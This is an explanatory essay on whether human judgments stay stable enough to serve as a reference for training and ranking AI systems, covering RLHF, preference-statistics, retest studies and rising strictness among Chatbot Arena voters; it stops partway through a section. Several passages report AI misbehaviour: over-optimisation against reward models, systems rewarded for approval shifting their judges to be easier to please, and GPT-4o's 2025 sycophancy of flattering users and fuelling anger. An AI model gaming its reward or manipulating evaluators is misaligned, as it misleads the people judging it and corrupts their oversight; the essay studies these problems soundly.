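# Whether human evaluations can serve as a stable reference for AI systems optimised against them

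## How human judgment becomes a target for AI systems, and the ways it can move

In human evaluation of AI systems, people judge what the systems produce, for example by choosing the better of two answers, rating a summary from one to seven, or deciding whether a reply is acceptable. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, depend on these judgments because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, although most people recognise one when they see it. Developers use the judgments to train models, choose between versions before a release, and rank finished models. In all of these uses, the judgments serve as the *reference* for what counts as better.

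Developers usually collect human judgments during one period and then treat them as a fixed reference. In relying on such a *snapshot*, they assume, often without saying so, that the same people would judge the same answers in roughly the same way if asked again later. Sometimes they would not. A system tuned hard to the snapshot could then be excellent by a standard that nobody holds any more, or it could still be fine, depending on what changed.

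### Training, selection and ranking

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system tries something, receives a number called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to high rewards. Traditionally, an engineer writes the rule that sets the reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from people's reactions instead, which helps with tasks where success is hard to define. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to two groups working independently in 2011, but the paper people usually cite for it appeared in 2017.

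*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes experiments with simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors watched two clips of the system's behaviour, each a second or two long, and picked the better one in three to five seconds. About an hour of this was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. Having people judge every attempt would have been far too expensive, so the researchers trained a second network to predict which clip a person would pick and used it to generate the rewards. Such a network is called a *reward model*, and it stands in for the people during training.

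Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of the time. They hired about 40 contractors, who wrote good answers to a range of requests, and trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked sets of four to nine machine-written answers to the same request. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 paired comparisons. The researchers used these comparisons to train a reward model, which takes a request and an answer and returns a single number that is higher for the kind of answer the contractors preferred.

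In the last step, which involves no people, the language model answers a new request, the reward model scores the answer, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model towards higher scores. The algorithm also applies a penalty that grows with the KL divergence, a measure of how far the language model's output distribution has moved from its starting point. The penalty is meant to limit *over-optimisation*, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while real approval stalls or falls.

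The result was InstructGPT. The contractors preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The method allows new comparisons between rounds of training, but Ouyang and colleagues drew most of theirs from earlier models that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. The judgments also came from a small group, and the researchers say the procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of particular people, mostly their contractors and themselves.

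Selection is a cruder method, in which a company makes several variants of a model, shows them to people and keeps the one they like best. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this works for ChatGPT. Once a candidate looks promising in internal tests, a small number of users try it, and the company looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, their side-by-side preferences and how they use it. If a company chooses this way release after release, the models it keeps will lean towards whatever the clicks favour, even though no algorithm adjusts the model after each click.

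Chatbot Arena, a website that opened in 2023, ranks models publicly by human votes. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes, and only then learns the models' names. The press, the industry and academics follow the resulting leaderboard. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, showed how easily developers can also use such a ranking to select and train models. They identified 27 private variants that Meta tested on the site in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, under a policy that let some companies publish only their best-scoring variant. The top score out of 27 will partly reflect luck. In a separate experiment, they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70 percent, and its win rate on a test built from Arena-style requests rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent.

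### The arithmetic of a paired choice

Reward models and the Arena leaderboard share a piece of statistics from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model. It gives every answer a hidden number *r*, its reward, and says that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If A has a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1, the gap is 1 and the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about a 73 percent probability that the evaluator chooses A. The probability is 50 percent when there is no gap. Christiano and colleagues compare the formula to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points estimates the probability that one beats the other. Training a reward model means finding the rewards that make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

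The formula is a simplification. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out that it assumes only reward differences matter and preferences are transitive (someone who prefers A to B and B to C will generally prefer A to C). People violate both assumptions in practice.

If two answers have rewards of 12 and 11, the reward model predicts a 73 percent chance that a person will choose the first, the same as for rewards of 2 and 1. Adding a constant to the rewards of all answers to a request changes none of the predicted choices, even if the constant differs between requests. This is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls a reward model a proxy and "not an absolute measurement device". Ouyang and colleagues had to choose a zero point, so they set the average reward of the contractors' own written answers to zero.

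The reward *r* depends only on the request and the answer, not on who judged or when. Suppose people prefer A to B 73 percent of the time in January and 27 percent of the time in June, and a developer pools equal numbers of votes from each month. The pooled share is 50 percent, so the fitted rewards are equal and the reward model predicts that people are indifferent, which was true in neither month. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) object more generally that existing methods model a person's preferences with one static reward function. Their formalism labels each reward with the state of mind of the person judging, so the same event can be worth different amounts to the same person at different times.

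### Absolute and relative verdicts

Comparisons are one of several ways to collect human judgments. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons over numerical scores because people found comparisons easier to give in some domains. Ouyang and colleagues also collected ratings from one to seven, and a thumbs-down click rates a single answer on its own. A choice between items seen together is a *relative verdict*, while a score or a label like "unacceptable" is an *absolute verdict*, because the judge has to compare the item with a standard kept in mind.

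Chatbot Arena asks visitors both to compare two answers and to judge whether either is good enough. They can vote for the left answer, the right answer, a tie, or "both are bad". Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, give a simple model of how visitors vote. The voter perceives some quality in each answer and has a threshold that an answer must reach. If neither answer reaches it, the vote is "both are bad"; otherwise the better answer wins. For example, if the answers have perceived qualities of 7 and 5, a voter with a threshold of 4 picks the first. If the same voter's threshold later rises to 8, the vote becomes "both are bad", although the first answer still looks better than the second.

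Relative verdicts should therefore be steadier than absolute ones when standards rise, and older work in psychology suggests the same. However, Chen and colleagues note that a higher threshold removes some pairs from the decisive votes, and if those pairs differ from the ones that remain, the stronger model's share of wins can change without any change in people's preferences.

### Four ways the reference can move

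The most familiar way human judgment moves is through *noise*, when a person judges the same answer differently for no systematic reason, perhaps from tiredness or inattention. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. On average, people changed their answer to the same case 6 to 20 percent of the time. Developers have long allowed for some noise. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10 percent chance that a person answers at random, which lowers the 73 percent in the example above to 71 percent and means that even a hopeless answer wins 5 percent of the time. Noise of this kind makes preferences look weaker than they are, so developers need more judgments. But it doesn't favour one answer over another, so enough data will still give the right ranking.

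*Drift* is systematic, and more data from the same period won't remove it. It comes in two forms with very different consequences. In a *level shift*, all items score higher or lower but keep their order. In a *reordering*, people's priorities change, so they rank the items differently. The invented scores below show three answers to one question, rated out of ten in an early period and again later, under each form of drift.

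| Answer | Early score | Later score after a level shift | Later score after a reordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: long and thorough | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| B: short, with sources | 7 | 5 | 8 |
| C: short and vague | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Average | 6.3 | 4.3 | 6.3 |

A system tuned to the early scores will write answers like A. After the level shift, its ratings drop by two points and users may complain that it has got worse, but A is still the best answer available and retraining on new scores would change nothing. After the reordering, people prefer brevity, so the system scores 6 when a shorter answer would score 8. Someone who tracks only the average score would react to the level shift and miss the reordering, even though only the reordering changes which answer is best.

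A level shift can still cause problems when a developer mixes absolute scores from different periods. If B received its 7 early and A received its 6 later, B ranks higher in the pooled data even though judges in both periods prefer A. Uneven shifts are a subtler problem because they can change the gap between scores without changing their order. If A had fallen to 6 and B only to 5.5, A would still rank higher, but the gap would have halved. The size of the gap matters when the reward is weighed against a KL penalty or other reward signals.

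The order of priorities in human evaluations can change quickly, even if nobody's values do. During InstructGPT's training, Ouyang and colleagues prioritised helpfulness when it conflicted with other aims, but for the final evaluations they told the contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. Because of this deliberate change, the best answer to a harmful request could differ between training and evaluation.

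The last way human judgment can move is through *influence by the AI system itself*. This may look like a level shift or a reordering in the scores, and differs in its cause. There is no particular reason for ordinary drift to favour the system being judged. But a system that is rewarded for people's reactions can gain by making those people easier to please, and Carroll and colleagues argue that common training methods implicitly reward this. Approval could then rise because the answers improved or because the judges changed, and a developer can't tell which from the ratings alone.

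All of this concerns judgments of the same, unchanged item. Ratings also change because a company updates the model behind a product name, users ask harder questions, or different people do the rating. Anyone who wants to show that people's judgments have changed has to rule out these causes first.

### Goodhart's law

Discussions of AI training often cite Goodhart's law, usually stated as "a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target". The original concerned British monetary policy. In his memoir *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) recalls estimating for the Bank of England how much money people would want to hold at given incomes and interest rates. The relationship looked stable, and the Bank used it to argue against direct controls on lending. A new system replaced those controls in 1971. Within a couple of years the relationship had broken down for the broad measure of money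 that the Bank preferred, though it held for a narrower one. Other developed countries had similar trouble, almost always worst for the measure their central bank had chosen as its indicator. In a "jocular footnote" for a 1975 conference in Australia, Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity will collapse once a government relies on it for control.

Goodhart blamed much of the British breakdown on the new regime, which encouraged banks to compete for deposits and so changed the behaviour behind the statistics. The match between a reward model's score and people's real approval is a similar regularity. It holds for the kinds of answers people have already compared, but training pushes the system towards other kinds. The match can fail even if no judge changes their mind, so over-optimisation is a separate hazard from drift, and a perfectly stable reference would not remove it.

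### Whether judgments last, and whether they were right

People also confuse the stability of judgments with their quality. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, list the usual pipeline's assumptions: that people have a preference about an answer, that the rating task captures it, and that pooling recovers the truth when raters disagree. One of their examples is a rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative", when a developer might have meant "emotionally supportive" or "practical". This rater may have excellent *test-retest reliability*, meaning that their judgments of the same item on two occasions agree closely, even though they are measuring something other than what the developer wanted.

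In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, because users who tried it seemed to like it, although some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. The company began withdrawing the update within days because the model flattered people, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. It later called the launch "the wrong call". In its account, OpenAI did not blame a change in users' tastes between test and launch. The tests lacked a good signal for sycophancy, so user judgments collected the day before release would have misled the company just as badly.

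When a person reverses a judgment, the new one is not necessarily better than the old one. Keswani and colleagues want AI systems to follow changes that come from reflection and ignore those that come from fatigue, but a record of choices alone does not show why a judgment changed. Asking the same person twice measures only whether their judgment is stable. Determining whether it is right requires outside evidence, such as a checkable fact, a later outcome or the verdict of a more careful judge.

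## How consistently the same person repeats a judgment

Developers rarely ask the same person to judge the same answer twice, so most datasets of human feedback don't record how stable each person's judgments are. The most thorough repeated measurements in AI research come from asking people which of two patients should receive a kidney. The subject is far removed from chatbots, but the task has the same form as the comparisons used to train a reward model.

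### Kidney decisions over two weeks

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, ran two online studies with up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session contained 60 pairs of invented patients, who differed in features such as the years of life they would gain, their dependants and their time on the waiting list. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients swapped from left to right and the features shuffled to make the pairs harder to recognise. The studies recruited 30 and 82 people, but many dropped out. The results include only the 19 and 52 who answered at least half of the questions.

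Three of the six repeated pairs were meant to be easy. In one, the two patients had waited equally long, but the first would gain twice as many years of life, had a dependant, could work afterwards and was less obese. The other three pairs were meant to divide people. For example, one patient might have a dependant and a longer wait, while the other would gain ten more years of life.

Boerstler and colleagues defined stability as the share of times a person made their own more frequent choice. Someone who picks patient A eight times out of ten is 80 percent stable. Stability was about 99 percent for the easy pairs in both studies and 86 to 88 percent for the three divisive pairs in the second study. In the first study, only one pair divided people much, and its stability was 90 percent. The researchers estimated that people changed their answers in controversial cases about 10 to 18 percent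 of the time overall. Individuals varied widely. Some chose almost at random on a divisive pair and others always gave the same answer, but only 5 of the 52 people in the second study were fully consistent on all six pairs.

Carelessness explains these inconsistencies poorly. On the divisive pairs, people took longer when they departed from their usual choice. For one pair, they took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 seconds when they made their usual choice. The second study also asked people to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2 percent of the time. The number of differences within a pair didn't matter much either, since one of the easy pairs differed on all five features and was still 99 percent stable.

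The closeness of the decision mattered more. The researchers used each person's answers to estimate how much weight that person gave to each feature, then added up the weights to get a priority score for each patient. On the divisive pairs, people changed their minds more when the two scores were close (the correlation between the gap and stability was 0.43). Keswani and colleagues found the same in their larger follow-up, which analysed 404 people who completed three to five sessions. People in the follow-up were also less stable if they took more features into account or took longer to decide. The researchers had designed some of its repeated pairs to involve more trade-offs, and people were less stable on those too. But in both studies the researchers could only estimate from people's answers how close a decision was for each person, so the link between closeness and stability has not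 been shown to be causal.

This is partly reassuring, because the Bradley-Terry model already assumes that choices between nearly equal options will be close to a coin toss, and a mistake between such options does little harm. But Boerstler and colleagues point out that difficult cases are also the most informative about where a person draws the line. Modelling that person's priorities precisely therefore requires the answers that are most likely to change.

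The changes in people's answers suggest that some people's priorities drifted a little within two weeks, on top of the noise. If the changes were only noise, sessions a week apart should disagree no more than sessions a day apart. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session and found that agreement between the models fell slightly as the gap between sessions grew (a correlation of −0.12). For the 153 people who were least stable on both of the study's measures, models trained on one session also got worse at predicting later answers in three of four tests. The steadier half of the participants changed too, tending to rely more and more on the feature that mattered most to them. They may have been settling on a view or getting tired.

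### A retest with chatbot answers

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small retest that is much closer to how developers collect feedback. In the main study, people compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Only one answer drew on stored personal information. People rated each pair on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

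They preferred the same answer in 51 of the 75 cases (68 percent). They did so in 34 of the 46 cases (74 percent) where they had first rated it "much better", and in 17 of the 29 (59 percent) where they had first rated it "slightly better". With so few comparisons, sampling error alone leaves a range of roughly 57 to 77 percent for the overall figure, and ten people are weak evidence about users in general. The gap between strong and weak preferences could also be chance, although it is in the same direction as in the kidney studies.

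An agreement rate of 68 percent sounds worse than it is, because both answers contain noise. Suppose a person picks answer A with probability *p* on each occasion, and the occasions are independent. The two choices match if the person picks A twice, which has probability *p*², or B twice, which has probability (1 − *p*)²:

agreement = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

If *p* is 0.8, agreement is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, so the retest result is consistent with people favouring one answer four times out of five. That preference corresponds to a reward gap of about 1.4 in the Bradley-Terry model.

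| Chance of picking the usual favourite | Expected agreement between two occasions |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 52% |
| 70% | 58% |
| 80% | 68% |
| 90% | 82% |
| 99% | 98% |

Stability as Boerstler and colleagues define it is close to *p* itself, so the kidney figures need converting before they can be compared with this one. A stability of 86 percent implies that a person's answers on any two occasions agree about 76 percent of the time, or a little more because people differ. The chatbot preferences were therefore somewhat less stable than the divisive kidney choices, by about 8 points after conversion instead of 18 before it.

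The formula assumes that everyone is equally inconsistent, which is probably wrong. Agreement of 68 percent would also result if people had fixed preferences for 36 percent of the pairs and tossed a coin for the rest (0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.68). Asking each question ten times instead of twice can distinguish these possibilities. Someone who favours A 80 percent of the time gives ten identical answers only about 11 percent of the time, whereas in the mixed case more than a third of the judgments never change. The kidney data look like the mixed case, because on each divisive pair in the second study, between 15 and 23 people never changed their answer, far more than if everyone had leaned 86 to 14. The five-point scale also complicates the chatbot retest, since anyone who moved from "slightly better" to "about the same" would count as disagreeing without having reversed their preference.

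Low reliability also limits a reward model's measured accuracy. If people pick their favourite 80 percent of the time, a model that identified every favourite correctly would still match only 80 percent of recorded choices. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* dropped the weaker preferences because they were so inconsistent, and its model predicted 72.8 percent of the remaining "much better" verdicts. By the formula above, the ceiling for those verdicts is about 85 percent. The model did almost as well as a person's own answer from three days earlier, which would have predicted 74 percent. But its accuracy was measured only on the clear cases, and removing the close ones did not make people's judgments of them more consistent.

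People can judge the same thing differently a second time, even when the judgment depends little on taste. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two chatbot answers were and later saw some pairs again in reverse order. They repeated their exact rating in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning. As with the kidneys, the easy cases were almost perfectly stable, and people gave identical answers the top rating in 46 of 48 judgments.

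### What more judgments can fix

If a person's errors are independent, collecting more judgments from them is a good way to identify their preference. Someone who picks their favourite 80 percent of the time will pick it in most of five independent attempts 94 percent of the time. For a close call, where they pick it only 60 percent of the time, the same level of certainty takes about 60 attempts. Developers usually ask several people once each rather than one person repeatedly, which can reveal what the group prefers but not what any individual does.

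A shared bias does not shrink in this way. If each rating is the right score plus a bias *b* that everyone shares plus independent noise with standard deviation σ, the expected squared error of an average of *n* ratings is:

*b*² + σ²/*n*

Suppose raters on a ten-point scale all give one extra point for confident wording, and their ratings also vary randomly with a standard deviation of 2 points. Averaging 400 ratings instead of 4 cuts the typical random error from 1 point to 0.1, but the average for a confidently worded answer is still biased upward by 1 point.

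Real inconsistency may also skew ratings in one direction. Ghafouri and colleagues analysed PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rated the harmfulness of requests from 0 to 100. The less consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points lower than the rest, and removing the least consistent people flipped the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of requests. The researchers conclude that inconsistent raters tend to be more permissive. Some of the effect could come from the scale, though, because a person who rates nearly everything at 95 has less room to be inconsistent than someone who uses the middle of the scale. The result shows that the choice of which raters count as reliable can change the verdict, but not that the consistent raters were right.

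The effect of errors also depends on which pairs they fall on. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained small reward models on preference data after reversing some of the choices. Reversing a random 30 percent left the smaller of two models with more than 61 percent accuracy, while reversing the 30 percent of pairs with the smallest reward gaps nearly destroyed the signal. Wu reversed every choice on these close pairs, which is a systematic error rather than noise. People are least stable on such pairs, but if they still pick their favourite 70 percent of the time, they leave a weak signal in the right direction, and more data can strengthen it.

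### Preferences that form when someone asks

Averaging judgments assumes that there is an underlying opinion to recover. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that often there is none, drawing on sixty years of research into surveys and decisions. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to some political questions bore little relation to the answers they gave when asked again at another time. Many seemed to have no opinion, but answered anyway to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Researchers call such answers *non-attitudes*.

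Sometimes people care about a matter but work out what they prefer only when asked, using whatever considerations come to mind. These are *constructed preferences*, and how a question is asked can change them. People choose differently when told of a 90 percent survival rate than when told of a 10 percent death rate. They sometimes pick A over B in a direct choice and then give B the higher score.

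Treating all inconsistent judgments as one kind of noise would hide differences that matter for training. If someone chooses A in 75 percent of contexts, Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a reward model can reasonably treat this as a weak preference for A. If the person has no real preference (a non-attitude), the model has nothing to learn from the choice. If the choice depends on wording or layout, the model may learn to exploit the wording or layout.

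In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, the same person's scores for identical or nearly identical items differed by at least 15 points in about 20 percent of 683 pairs. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave the same neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Researchers sorted 44 cases with differences of at least 15 points and labelled 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. Those proportions apply only to such inconsistent ratings, not to ratings in general.

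In PluriHarms, a person's scores for differently worded versions of the same request were within 15 points of each other 71 percent of the time and more than 30 points apart 17 percent of the time. One person scored a request to override a reactor's safety systems at 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

All of these are absolute judgments, so they are weaker evidence about preferences than they first appear. A polite greeting has no obvious score, so a person might rate it 10 one day and 100 the next and still prefer it to a rude reply every time.

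Probably no one in the kidney studies had an opinion about these invented patients before seeing them, so participants must have formed their preferences on the spot. Yet in the easy cases they formed the same preference 99 percent of the time over two weeks, whatever the layout. A preference formed on the spot can therefore be stable. Ghafouri and colleagues cite a theory from public opinion research that explains both results. In this theory, people hold many considerations and sample a few of them when asked. If nearly all of the considerations favour one patient, any sample will give the same answer. If they conflict, the answer depends on which ones come to mind.

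Ghafouri and colleagues concede that people probably have stable preferences when the responses they compare clearly differ in quality. They leave open the disputed question of how much of the data used in practice consists of such clear cases. Their argument is strongest for contested questions, such as whether an answer is politically neutral or how harmful a request is, and developers particularly want guidance on these questions.

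Wu offers a different kind of evidence for constructed preferences. Fifty people compared pairs of AI answers and explained their choices. Four times per person, Wu swapped the answers, so that the page asking for an explanation showed the rejected answer as the chosen one. People did not object in 91 percent of the 200 swaps, and some justified their choice with details that appeared only in the answer they had rejected. This is a good reason to distrust explanations people give after choosing. It is weaker evidence that the choices were unstable, because the two answers were no longer side by side, people had little reason to suspect a swap, and Wu did not ask them to choose again.

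### Criteria that change during grading

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) describes people who revised their standard as they worked, whereas the people discussed so far had either a fixed standard or none. Nine experienced developers had up to 40 minutes to build automatic checks for a language model's output. The model had to pick out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets and describe them, without extracting hashtags. The developers used a tool that suggested criteria and asked them to grade examples as good or bad, and they thought aloud while the researchers watched.

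The developers needed criteria to grade outputs, but they had to grade outputs to work out what those criteria were. The researchers call this *criteria drift*. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw unexpected kinds of failure, although the tool required them to finish the round and start another to do so. The same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them, for example, initially failed any output in which the model had extracted something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, both wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns. Another participant had to rethink whether "Nike" was acceptable when the tweet said "#Nike", and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

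The graders' standard changed, and they could explain why, whereas noise would have scattered their verdicts around a fixed standard. An early grade and a late grade may therefore disagree because the grader used different standards, in which case averaging them recovers neither standard. The changes will not necessarily cancel out across people either, since two developers loosened the same rule.

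The two kinds of criteria drift can also affect a trained system differently. When an evaluator starts accepting outputs with mostly proper nouns instead of only proper nouns, more outputs pass, but one with only proper nouns can still rank above one with a few mistakes, much as in a level shift. A new criterion can reorder the outputs, because the one that was previously the best may violate it.

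People can hide a change in their standards by trying to be consistent. One participant twice marked an output as bad only to match earlier grades, without believing it was bad. Such a grader would do well on a retest while applying a rule they no longer believed in. Other participants went back and corrected their earlier grades, which made their records less consistent but more accurate.

Shankar and colleagues suspect that a person's criteria may never fully settle, because they depend on the outputs the person has seen. Their sessions were too short to test this, and they did not measure how many verdicts changed. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, followed one expert through repeated readings of three Sumerian myths, months apart. Each time, the expert divided the texts into segments and labelled each segment's function in the story. The divisions stayed much the same,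 but the labels changed because the expert started much the same sequence of functions one step earlier or later. The study covered only one reader, but a single agreement rate would have missed this pattern.

Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, examined more directly how seeing outputs affects people's criteria. They asked ten experts (dietitians and maths teachers) and ten lay users to write criteria for a good answer after reading only the request, then to revise or add to them after reading three AI answers. One dietitian added a rule against recommending the paleo diet after an answer had recommended it. The experts wrote no criteria about visual formatting beforehand, but afterwards they wrote an average of 1.4 in nutrition and 1.8 in maths. Because the instructions invited additions, what people added is more informative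 than the fact that they added something. Much of it responded to errors in the answers or to features they had liked, such as bullet points and an encouraging tone.

Criteria that people write after reading one model's answers partly reflect that model's habits and mistakes. If a developer reuses the criteria for a later model with different habits, they may leave out things the same people would have noticed if they had read the later model's answers first.

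## How standards change as AI systems improve

People can revise their criteria within a single session of grading one model's output. Chatbot users could similarly revise theirs over a year or more as better models are released. Users have complained that nearly every popular chatbot "got dumber". Sometimes the company had changed the underlying model. But these users are comparing the chatbot with what they expected, so rising expectations would produce the same complaints about an unchanged model.

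Separating the two explanations requires people to judge the same unchanged models over a long period without knowing which models they are. Chatbot Arena's operators created these conditions more or less by accident. They left old models in rotation beside new ones and published the log of the site's blind votes. Chen and colleagues used the log to test whether the voters had changed.

### Unchanged models, harsher verdicts

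The log covers about 1.8 million votes from April 2023 to August 2024. Chen and colleagues kept only votes between two "frozen" models, meaning models whose weights anyone can download or dated versions that a company promises not to alter, such as gpt-4-0613. They excluded 23 names that could point to a changing model, such as gemini-pro. This left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs of models.

They then estimated how the chance of a "both are bad" vote changed over time within each pair. Their regression gives every pair its own baseline, so that a month with many weak models is not mistaken for voters becoming harsher. Within pairs, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The average over the whole period was 17.1 percent.

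Few pairs stayed on the site for long. Voters cast 92 percent of these votes in 2024, and the typical vote concerned a pair that the site showed for only about two months. The long trend therefore combines many short, overlapping ones, and small errors in linking them can add up. Comparing the same pairs in two periods avoids this problem. Fourteen pairs received at least 50 votes both in May to October 2023 and in February to August 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes rose in all fourteen, on average from 15.5 to 23.3 percent. The later votes came about five months after the earlier ones, so the average rise was 1.5 points a month.

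The figure of 1.71 points a month may be somewhat high for the whole period because it relies heavily on data from 2024. In the month-by-month estimates, rejection of the same pair was 6.5 points above its May 2023 level by December and 17.8 points above it by August 2024, a rise of about 1.2 points a month. For the few pairs that voters judged for at least six months, the rate is 1.1. Chen and colleagues quote an annual rate of about 21 points, but 13 to 18 fits these longer comparisons better, which is still a large change in how voters judged the same pair.

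Meanwhile, the models on the site improved a great deal. A model drawn from the August 2024 votes would be expected to score about 78 percent against one drawn from the May 2023 votes, counting a tie as half a win. But voters also became stricter, which roughly offset the better answers, so "both are bad" made up a similar share of all votes, including those on new models, in the first month (19.4 percent) and the last (20.6 percent).

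### The threshold model with numbers

LMArena, the organisation that later ran the site, describes the option as a way to report that both responses "aren't up to your standards". In Chen and colleagues' threshold model, a voter chooses this option when the better of the two perceived qualities, *q*_A and *q*_B, is below the threshold *r*:

max(*q*_A, *q*_B) < *r*

Suppose that the perceived quality of each model's answers is normally distributed across requests, with a standard deviation of 1. The stronger model averages 1 and the weaker one 0.5, the two vary independently, and there are no ties. If the voter's threshold is 0.5, the stronger model's answer falls short 31 percent of the time and the weaker model's 50 percent, so both fall short 0.31 × 0.50 = 15 percent of the time. If the threshold rises to 0.75, these rates rise to 40 and 60 percent, and the voter rejects both answers 24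 percent of the time. Raising the threshold by a quarter of a standard deviation is therefore enough to produce roughly the rise seen in the fourteen pairs.

The same rise could have other causes, as the last two rows below show.

| Situation | Average qualities | Threshold | Both rejected | Stronger model's share of the remaining votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 15% | 65% |
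| Voters raise the threshold | 1 and 0.5 | 0.75 | 24% | 66% |
| Voters notice more flaws in both answers | 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.5 | 24% | 66% |
| Only the stronger model gets worse | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 25% | 50% |

In this example, a higher threshold barely changes the stronger model's share of decisive votes, because that model has the better answer in about 59 percent of the comparisons that drop out, close to its initial share of 65 percent. The result is almost a pure level shift, though this may not hold for other distributions.

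If voters notice more flaws and rate both answers lower by the same amount, their votes change exactly as they would if the voters had raised their threshold for an acceptable answer. No analysis of the votes can distinguish these two causes, and Chen and colleagues call a voter pickier in either case. If only the stronger model gets worse, rejections rise by about as much, but the model also loses its lead. Its share of decisive votes is therefore an important check on whether rejections rose because voters became pickier or because the model got worse.

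### Harder questions, altered servers and a redesigned website

Answers can get worse even when a model's weights stay fixed. People may ask harder questions, or a company may run the model with different settings. A redesigned page could also change how people vote. Chen and colleagues estimated the trend in 28 ways to allow for such changes, and every estimate was positive, ranging from 0.97 to 2.61 points a month. A selection of these estimates shows how much the trend depends on which votes are included.

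| Votes included, or adjustment made | Monthly rise in "both are bad" (points) |
|---|---|
| All votes on frozen pairs | 1.71 |
| Adjusted for the request's language, difficulty and length, and for follow-up turns | 1.57 |
| Easy English requests without follow-up questions | 1.30 |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic versions only | 1.41 |
| Downloadable models only | 2.12 |
| Models whose answers kept a stable length | 1.16 |
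| Trend within periods between 11 major page changes | 2.61 |
| Trend within periods between all 56 page changes | 1.03 |
| Final week excluded | 1.56 |

A change in the requests is the hardest explanation to rule out. A single language model later tagged every request in the log for difficulty, so the tags mean the same thing in both years. But the log contains no text, so it can't be used to compare verdicts on identical requests. Chen and colleagues instead calculated that the unrecorded features of requests would have to matter 36 times as much as the recorded ones to explain the whole trend.

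That number is less reassuring than it seems because the calculation assumes that a complete description of every request would explain only 2.6 percent of the variation in votes on a given pair, compared with the 2 percent that the recorded features explain. If a complete description would explain 10 percent, the unrecorded features would need to matter only 2.7 times as much as the recorded ones. If it would explain 23 percent, they would need to matter only as much as the recorded ones. Nobody knows the right figure, but the wording of a request could plausibly have a large effect on whether the two answers satisfy people.

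There is also direct evidence that something besides the voters changed. Only eight of the 40 frozen models with enough data kept a stable answer length. Answers from Llama 3 70B, a downloadable model, grew by nearly 6 percent a month, even after adjusting for request length. Its weights can't have changed, so either the requests or the way the site ran the model did. Rejection rose about a third less among the stable models than in the full sample. But the stable models also differ from the rest in strength and in when they were on the site, so we can't attribute the whole difference to changes in the requests or in how the site ran the models.

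Changes to the website explain less of the rise in rejections. Chen and colleagues used the public history of its code to date every change to the voting page. Rejections jumped no more at the eleven major changes than at comparison dates without one. In the last week of the log, traffic rose by almost a third and rejections rose sharply for reasons nobody has identified, but the trend remains when that week is excluded. After accounting for everything the log records, the rise is still at least one point a month.

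Later data show that the mix of requests can change quickly. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, from 2025, reports a substantial increase in hard requests and coding. It also reports a sharp fall in requests labelled "instruction following", largely because the operators switched to a stricter labelling model. The accompanying dataset includes the full text of 140,000 conversations and the votes on them, including votes of "both are bad". Researchers could use it to look for repeated requests, but it covers only a few months of 2025.

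### The same voters and the newcomers

Ratings of an unchanged product often fall over time. Researchers who study online reviews usually attribute this to a change in who is rating, as enthusiasts buy first and more critical customers follow. If such a change fully explained the trend on Chatbot Arena, the trend would disappear when each voter is compared with their own earlier votes.

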